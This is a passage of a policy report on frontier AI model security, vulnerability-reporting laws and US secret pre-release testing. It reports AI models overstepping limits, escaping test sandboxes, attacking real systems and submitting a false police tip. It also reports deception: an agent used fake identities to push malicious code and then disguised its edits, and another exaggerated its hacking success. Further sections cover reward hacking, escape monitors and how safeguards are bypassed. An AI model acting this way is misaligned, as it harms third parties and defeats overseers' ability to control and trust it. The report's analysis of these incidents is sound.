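The final law and a later regulation contain safeguards against theft. The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) limits information about flaws that have no fix to those who need to know it, and requires ENISA to protect the platform and report any breach of it. The maker can mark a report as sensitive, and the national team that first receives it may then delay forwarding it. In rare cases, the team can also temporarily withhold the details from ENISA, for example if sharing them would harm its country's essential interests.

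*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when a team may delay sharing a report. The team must first conclude that the danger of sharing outweighs the benefit and that limits on handling the report would not be enough. One of several further conditions must also hold, such as that the maker expects to have a fix within 72 hours or that the report contains enough information to build an exploit. A team may also withhold a report from a counterpart that attackers have recently breached or that cannot keep it confidential.

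These rules leave fewer places from which someone could steal a report, but the first national team still receives it. The fear of misuse remains largely unaddressed, because neither the two articles nor the later regulation forbids a government from using a reported flaw to spy.

Even so, a European report is worth less to a spy agency than a Chinese one. At least one attacker already has the flaw and the maker is working on a fix, so in the simple model p is 1 and h is very high. The agency might be able to use the flaw for days or weeks. A report could be more valuable as a warning. If the unidentified attacker was an EU country's own intelligence service, that service might learn that the maker had detected the attack and have time to hide the evidence.

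Most flaws that AI developers find fall outside the EU's reporting duty. The law's introductory text exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. If attackers later exploit one, the product's maker has to report it, not the developer that found it. At the rate in VulnCheck's sample, attackers would exploit only about 66 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November. An AI developer would have to report if attackers exploited a flaw in software that it sells in the EU. Makers may also report other flaws voluntarily.

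### Britain's equities process

GCHQ published its equities process in November 2018. Like the American charter, it starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. GCHQ may retain a flaw only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers.

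The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes three bodies. A technical panel brings together experts from the intelligence agencies. An Equity Board adds other departments as needed, and its chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. An oversight committee above them, led by the Centre's chief executive, checks that the process is working and can take up difficult cases.

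The criteria, which Tech Monitor lists, resemble the American ones. Officials ask what intelligence the flaw could produce, how much they rely on it, who else might find it, and what damage an attacker could do. They also consider whether users could protect themselves without a fix, for example by changing a setting. Ian Levy, then the Centre's technical director, said intelligence is not the only reason for secrecy, because disclosure can sometimes make a product's users less safe.

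The British and American processes differ most in who leads them. The NSA runs the secretariat of the American process. In Britain, the chief executive of the defensive centre has the final say, except in rare cases that go to GCHQ's director or the Foreign Secretary. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* suggests that Britain therefore gives more weight to preventing harm at home. But the chief executive also works for GCHQ, and the British process has no equivalent of the fixed seats that the American board gives to departments such as Commerce and Treasury.

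Britain also has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Its inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and observed a board meeting. They found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it had kept secret. The inspectors have been more active than SecurityWeek expected. It doubted that the oversight would matter, because the law forbids the Commissioner to jeopardise intelligence operations.

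Parliament's regulations made the inspections a legal duty in December 2022. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022* found that the process was working effectively and that officials gave adequate reasons. But the duty came without extra money, and IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records a budget cut of about 4% for the following year.

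The public still learns very little about the results. GCHQ does not have to publish how many flaws it keeps, and even a single count, like the American figure for 2023, would be an improvement. The Record describes a case from late 2022 in which GCHQ told Parliament's intelligence committee that its equities process had left it "no option" but to act on a cyber-security risk. Censors blacked out what GCHQ did. Disclosure seems most likely, but the published text does not confirm it.

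For an AI developer, it matters which part of GCHQ receives the report. Kevin Townsend reported for SecurityWeek that the National Cyber Security Centre has promised to disclose any flaw outsiders report to it and to keep those reports out of the equities process. If Anthropic sends a flaw to the Centre, Britain should therefore not keep it secret, though the promise does not expressly rule out using the flaw before a fix is ready. A developer that briefs GCHQ's intelligence staff directly cannot safely assume that the promise applies.

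The equities process applies if a GCHQ analyst uses a licensed model to find a flaw. It should also cover flaws that AISI finds while testing a model, because GCHQ runs the process for the whole government. In 2022, though, the Commissioner was still asking how GCHQ ensured it considered flaws found by other public bodies.

Sharing flaws between allies creates a larger gap. SecurityWeek reports that the American and British processes each exempt flaws received from the other country. If the NSA found a flaw with Mythos and passed it to GCHQ, the British board would not have to review it, even if British hospitals ran the affected software.

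The table compares these rules. Britain has two rows because the Centre treats outside reports differently from flaws that the government finds.

| System | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | May the recipient use the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 regulation | A company doing business in China discovers a flaw in a product it makes or uses | 48 hours | Industry ministry, which shares it with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | Probably; the security ministry can obtain reports through CNCERT/CC |
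| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a description, 14 days after a remedy for a final report | National response team and ENISA | The reporting rules do not forbid it; national law may |
| Britain, flaws the government finds | GCHQ or another public body finds or acquires a flaw | None published | GCHQ's equities process | Yes, if officials decide to retain it |
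| Britain, flaws outsiders report | Someone chooses to tell the National Cyber Security Centre | None | National Cyber Security Centre | It promises disclosure, but does not expressly rule out use before a fix |

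## Why agencies doubt that developers can keep control of their models

Anthropic can keep Mythos away from China or any other adversary only if it can stop people from stealing the model, using someone else's access or misusing their own. The model also has to stay within its instructions. Security agencies seldom say publicly that they distrust a developer on these points, so outsiders mostly have to infer the agencies' doubts from the incidents that could have caused them.

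### Stolen model weights

A customer normally uses a model by sending requests over the internet to computers that hold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can read a request, refuse it or close the customer's account. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's filters or monitoring.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief who had a model's weights would need little else to use it. The thief would need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights. Training a comparable model from scratch reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million and Google nearly $200 million.

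A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. A thief who took the weights of Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general use, would also have Mythos 5, its restricted model for vetted organisations, because the two have the same weights and differ only in the filters around them.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security, according to the attackers each should withstand. The first should stop amateurs, the second professionals looking for easy targets, the third criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the fourth routine operations by leading state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for the fifth level, says that level could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable institutions.

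RAND's higher security levels require tighter control over the weights. Most people who work with a model never need to copy it, so at the third level RAND recommends that staff reach the weights through interfaces that resist copying. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so a developer can also limit or watch for transfers that large.

A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that AI developers do not publish their current security levels and sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo from spring 2026, Rosen and Covino judged most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, though they did not rank individual companies. By 2024, RAND had counted one clear leak of a leading model and a second case that was open to debate. Neither leak could be undone. The models came from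 Meta and Mistral, and both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

Anthropic says it has done a great deal since. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, when the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights. The timing is also awkward, because the effort began in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

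On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was working with the companies to defend them. It gave no examples, and it had a reason to present itself as a protector that week. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) says the statement seemed to respond to press reports that the NSA was holding back research on cryptography. The claim is still easy to believe, because foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to target these companies.

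The government has been more specific about distillation, a cheaper form of copying in which one model is trained on the answers of another. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six AI firms based in China had used it to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Distillation needs a great many answers but no access to the weights. A later RAND report says that the know-how behind a model is much harder to contain than its weights, since it is spread across code, documents and the memories of employees. A rival could therefore catch up even if the weights were perfectly protected.

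The danger of theft justifies better security. Rosen and Covino propose federal standards for high-security data centres and a voluntary arrangement under which the NSA helps developers detect intruders. The danger does little to justify limiting the number of customers, because an ordinary customer never holds the weights. Distillation is a partial exception, since it works through customers' accounts, but the remedy is to find out who is behind an account and limit how much can be extracted through it.

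### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Unauthorised users were apparently using Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report about a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of information hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training work. They then used the model regularly, though not for attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

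Anthropic later confirmed a similar case, which may be the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it, drawing on Anthropic's August Risk Report. A few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outsider's tip in April and shut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

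David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak had been bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. The amateur group got in with an insider's help, which shows that the access controls were weak, and a spy service could recruit an insider too. But Lindner's claim about China is a guess, because nobody has published evidence that a spy service did so.

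Lindner's first claim follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each person with access has a probability q of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. With N people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each user has a one in a thousand chance of leaking access in a year, a programme with 100 users has a 10% chance of at least one leak that year. With 1,000 users the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is above 99%. The one in a thousand figure is invented, but for any small value the risk climbs quickly as a programme grows. Of the reasons to distrust developers' control, leaked access therefore most directly supports having fewer users.

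It is also less dangerous than theft, because the developer can close the account. The harm depends on how long the leak lasts, and two weeks is plenty of time with a model that can build an exploit overnight. Stronger checks on contractors, keys tied to particular machines and alerts for unusual use would lower both q and the time to discovery, and a developer could then give more defenders access at the same risk. In this case an outsider discovered the leak before Anthropic's own monitoring detected it, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it already has such controls.

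### Misuse by paying customers

Hackers can also misuse a model through ordinary accounts. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Models have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic later found that AI lets small groups run hacking campaigns at the level of a state, according to CyberScoop. Cybersecurity researchers also say that hackers used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government, according to a news article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

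Safeguards make such misuse harder without preventing it. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI said that its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. For biological misuse, this took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another that came out six months later. That large improvement would deter many casual offenders, but an intelligence service can easily spend seven hours, or even seven weeks, on the task.

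Safeguards can also be off without the developer realising. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic later had Claude search the exchanges, and staff read the 62 most worrying ones that had no innocent explanation and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that it probably had other similar problems it did not know about.

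Developers can reply that hosting a model at least gives them a chance to catch attackers. Anthropic detected the Chinese group because the hackers' requests passed through its systems. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have seen those requests. A government that drives every doubtful customer away from American models loses this chance to detect attacks, and the customers can switch to open-weight models, which are only months behind. This argument is good for ordinary models but weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to approved partners without its cyber safeguards, so the main protection is the choice of partner.

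The risk of misuse is thus a stronger reason to vet customers carefully than to limit their number. A hundred hospitals and water companies with known staff are probably safer customers than five anonymous firms. But vetting each applicant takes time and money, so in practice an agency that insists on thorough checks will also get fewer customers.

### What the models did in tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment and had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding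 with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched more widely, counted four incidents in total and found no others as severe.

In these cases the models had been told that everything was a simulation. The most serious incident came from a test in which they had not been told this. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It had enabled internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

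In the worst run, Mythos 5 was working as an agent, choosing and carrying out many steps without a person directing it. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who maintain the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the model from succeeding.

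The activity began on 25 July. AISI's staff noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides the origin of data. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Three days is a long time when a model can build an exploit in hours. AISI admitted it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

How much the setup was to blame is disputed. In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by exceeding the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, which weakens the explanation that the model thought the internet was part of the exercise.

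Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. In August it named two faults in its models, a tendency to explain away evidence that a target was real and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It suspects that flawed training exercises contributed, because a model learns to cheat if cheating earns it a high score. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company had already frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for repair. It has also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

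Those repairs did not cover every kind of test. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, some of them on government websites. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a Philadelphia police form with invented information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions forbade creating accounts or entering personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. In another case, a Claude model submitted forms on a different government site instead of stopping first, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Other models exploited flaws on outside servers.

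Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic says it briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies, and it has cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it trusts its monitoring. For an agency deciding how far to rely on a developer, the delay is probably more troubling than the tip, because a harmless form went unnoticed for weeks and a careful intrusion into a government network would have been harder to spot.

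These incidents are poor evidence for limiting sales, however. They happened during tests, before or apart from any use by customers, so they would have happened even if Anthropic had no customers. Most also happened with safeguards off. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, which nobody has proposed to restrict. Sealed test environments, clear written limits and monitors that can stop a run would address the danger directly. Governments should also be cautious about blaming developers alone, because AISI, a government laboratory, ran the most serious test, chose the settings and was slow to notice the problem.

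### Companies that assess their own models

A developer usually decides for itself how dangerous its new model is, and rating the model as more dangerous delays or reduces sales. Rosen and Covino point out that companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or never release them at all, and that outside testing of those models is voluntary and uneven.

Anthropic's own documents show how such assessments can go wrong. In February 2026, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as very low. In August it corrected that rating to low because it had overlooked the contractor platforms with the missing filters. After the summer's test incidents, it also raised its rating of the current risk of severe harm from its models' own misbehaviour from very low to low. A copy of Mythos 5 reviewed the August report for Anthropic and judged one section more reassuring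 than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it along with the section.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that later use. Even an honest company with plenty of time might have missed it. Competition also shortens the time for review. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused Anthropic of dropping its "veneer of safety" when it amended a core safety principle amid growing competition.

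Developers do not always have a commercial incentive to understate the dangers of their models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and a reputation for dangerous power can attract customers. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off general sale and says it has no plans to release an even more capable model, Model 2. Much of the evidence against the developers comes from their own disclosures, and they would soon disclose less if a government punished them each time.

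Outside testing is the natural answer to a conflict of interest, but it does not settle how many customers should have access to a model that passes. An outside audit would also help. The Next Web reports that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so.

### Government systems get hacked too

The agencies' own security record is mixed, so giving them more control may not be safer, even if developers cannot protect their models. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, Starks (2026) confirmed in November that intruders had got into a system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse public information. A source told him that the hack had not touched classified networks, but a spy who could see analysts' searches would still learn a good deal about American priorities. Hackers had also broken into FBI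 systems twice. Starks counts an intrusion at the NSA as well, but officials attributed that agency's recent outage to installing fixes.

The NSA's worst known loss was the EternalBlue exploit. A stolen copy of Mythos would be worse than any single exploit because it could keep finding new flaws indefinitely. An intelligence agency's classified networks are probably still harder to break into than the offices of a growing technology company. But when an agency obtains its own copy of the weights, the developer usually keeps the original, so a thief could steal the model from either place.

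### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency may distrust a developer that guards its model perfectly, because the developer can still refuse to let the government use the model as the government likes. The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026, over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, was about this kind of distrust.

The department argued that the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. It said it did not want to spy on Americans unlawfully. In court, the government added that it feared Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation the company disapproved of. The military needs equipment that works when commanders call on it, and a dispute over contract wording during a crisis could lead to deaths.

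Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered data that the government may lawfully buy into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It denied that it could switch off or change a model already running on the military's classified networks. It also pointed out a contradiction in the department's threats, since officials had spoken both of labelling the company a security risk and of using emergency powers to compel it to supply a product they considered essential.

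In late February the department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on American systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that accepted all lawful uses, though OpenAI said it still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and by April the courts had reached conflicting interim results. A federal judge in California had suspended the government's measures in March, while an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend a second designation under a different law.

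Despite the designation, the NSA was soon using Mythos Preview, reportedly with help from Anthropic's engineers. It is hard to believe that the department saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur while one of its most secretive agencies relied on the company's best model. A simpler explanation is that the department wanted leverage over the terms of use, and the NSA wanted the model more than it minded the terms. This is an inference from their conduct, as neither has publicly explained the difference.

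The department objected that Anthropic kept too much control over what its model would do, while critics of the company's security say it keeps too little. An official who holds both views might want the government to run its own copy, outside the company's control, and to buy from several developers so that no single one can delay an operation. Neither step requires Anthropic to have fewer private customers, and the first would add another set of weights for foreign spies to steal.

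## Secret testing before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites AI developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before other outsiders can use them. The NSA uses secret tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can formally refuse to hand over a model, but critics say that refusing has become too risky for any company.

### What the order provides

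Most of the order is about defending computers. Section 2 tells agencies to strengthen military, classified and civilian networks and creates the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It also directs CISA to help small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate. Section 4 makes AI-assisted hacking a priority for federal prosecutors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that agencies must pay for this work from their existing budgets.

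Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack computers. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it. He must first consult CISA, the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. He does not have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, although the agencies designing the system must.

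The Federal Register text contains no threshold. It says officials will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

Section 3 also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not say who decides if the two sides disagree about a partner.

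Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but under the order they come before the release to partners, which could be much earlier. If a developer gave a model to the government on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March and to the public on 1 June, the NSA would have had it for three months before the public did.

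The last clause of section 3 states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet issued with the order, repeats the promise. But the clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Section 5 also gives nobody an enforceable right under the order, so a developer that felt the government had broken the promise would have to sue under some other law.

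### From 90 days to 30

The administration considered several versions. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a framework for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. A later draft covered new models more generally and gave the government 90 days to review them.

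Trump planned to sign that draft on 21 May. According to R&D World, a research news site, he cancelled the ceremony hours before after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who was also advising the White House on AI. They argued that a 90-day review would slow American companies in their race with China. Trump told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". When the final order came out, Sacks called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying a release.

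The argument about China has some force. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a 90-day wait would use up nearly half of that lead and a 30-day wait about 15%. But a review delays only the release. The developer can keep improving the model and using it internally, so its research lead need not shrink.

A shorter review also gives testers less time to notice problems. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours and missed the model's most worrying behaviour. A 30-day review is far better than a one-day review, though nobody outside the government knows how long the classified tests take.

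### The companion memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is about using AI rather than checking it. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, military and intelligence agencies must work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable and operate within the law. NSPM-11 also directs the NSA, the intelligence director and the defence and energy departments to help companies secure their data centres and models.

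The memorandum calls for "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and for a range of suppliers, so that the government does not depend on one company. This was a natural precaution because the administration had been fighting with Anthropic since February.

NSPM-11 and the order together require the NSA's director to judge whether a new model is dangerously good at hacking and to get the best models to his own staff quickly. The ability to break into a well-defended network makes a model both more dangerous and more useful to his staff.

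### One model's path to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a model going through government review. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gathers the public statements. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the voluntary framework was ready, so the model's review shows what the government was doing informally in June and July. The table compares that review with the steps in the order.

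| Step | What happened with GPT-5.6 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approaches the government | OpenAI described its plans and the model's abilities to officials before the launch | Public, from OpenAI |
| The government tests the model | Any tests and results remain secret | Unknown |
| The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered | Any decision remains secret; the benchmark was not due until 1 August | Unknown |
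| Trusted partners get access | A small group got the model on 26 June, at the government's request, and OpenAI told the government who was taking part | Public, from OpenAI |
| The government accepts a wider release | Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light" | Reported |
| The public gets access | OpenAI released the model in July | Public |

Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The two launches were only about two weeks apart.

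The unknown steps matter most for judging whether the government acted sensibly. Officials may have found that GPT-5.6 could do serious damage and used the delay to warn the companies most at risk. They may instead have asked for the delay out of caution because they had no finished test, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

### The framework nobody has published

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and chose not to publish it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported on 7 August that many details of the new process remained confidential. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. Several senators have written to the administration asking for answers.

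One of the testing programme's limits did become public. The White House told major developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a hacker conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth".

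This exception is strange because testing before release matters more for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The administration may have reasoned that open-weight models are months behind and unlikely to cross the threshold, or it may not have wanted to slow a kind of AI it was promoting. The first reason will hold only until an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos Preview.

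On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean sending requests to a company's service like any other customer, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. He said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

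His remark is therefore good evidence of what the NSA wants, but not of what it has. The remark also goes beyond the order, which covers only models with advanced hacking skills. NSPM-11, however, would support a wider search for useful models.

### The NSA and CAISI

CAISI was testing new models before the NSA had a formal role in testing. Under the Biden administration, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give CAISI access to major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases then.

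That same month, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were arguing over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order settled the main point in the NSA's favour. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and other accounts said officials had told it to stop publishing its results.

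Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. He pointed to CAISI's reports warning American businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Businesses would get no such warning from an NSA test that stays classified.

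The administration has not explained how CAISI and the NSA now divide the work. CAISI evidently still has a role, because developers told both in 2026 about unexpected progress in cryptography. A sensible division would have the NSA run tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as how a foreign military protects its networks, and have CAISI run the rest and publish what it can. That would also give the government a second opinion from outside the intelligence agencies.

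### Reports of rejected models

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The article compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

VandeHei did not name the models, give dates or say who told him. "Pulled back" could refer to events that were already public, such as the restriction of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, but "rejected" would describe something not previously reported. The order does not give anyone the power to reject a model, so officials would have had to use another law or persuade a developer to comply. The same article reports that officials asked developers to pause some research on cryptography, which suggests that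 they normally make informal requests.

The claim fits what happened to GPT-5.6, and VandeHei had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". But it is a single unsourced sentence, and it cannot show how often the government stops a model or why.

He also wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for security. That is probably true for codebreaking, but harder to accept for testing in general, given CAISI's record.

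### The task force under Jay Clayton

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new group called the "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and government personnel director Scott Kupor among the group's members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups.

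*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (AFP, 2026) reported that the task force would have 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter in mid-October, so its findings should arrive in February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told developers to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

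*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) says the group has to rely on existing law to make companies behave responsibly. The group must also settle disputes inside the Cabinet, whose factions *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as "fiercely divided". Trump's announcement, as the Associated Press reported it, did not give the group power to approve models or overrule the NSA's director.

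VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton. That choice puts the official who oversees the intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy across the government. The Associated Press's list of members includes no one from CISA or CAISI, but the list may be incomplete.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, welcomed the group in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He argues that the industry can regulate itself effectively but that safety and public trust also require government involvement. The group could earn some of that trust by publishing the August framework along with its report.

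### Whether this is licensing

Under the order, a developer can release a model without getting permission or sharing it with anyone beforehand. The order sets no penalty, whereas a licensing system would penalise developers that released a model without permission.

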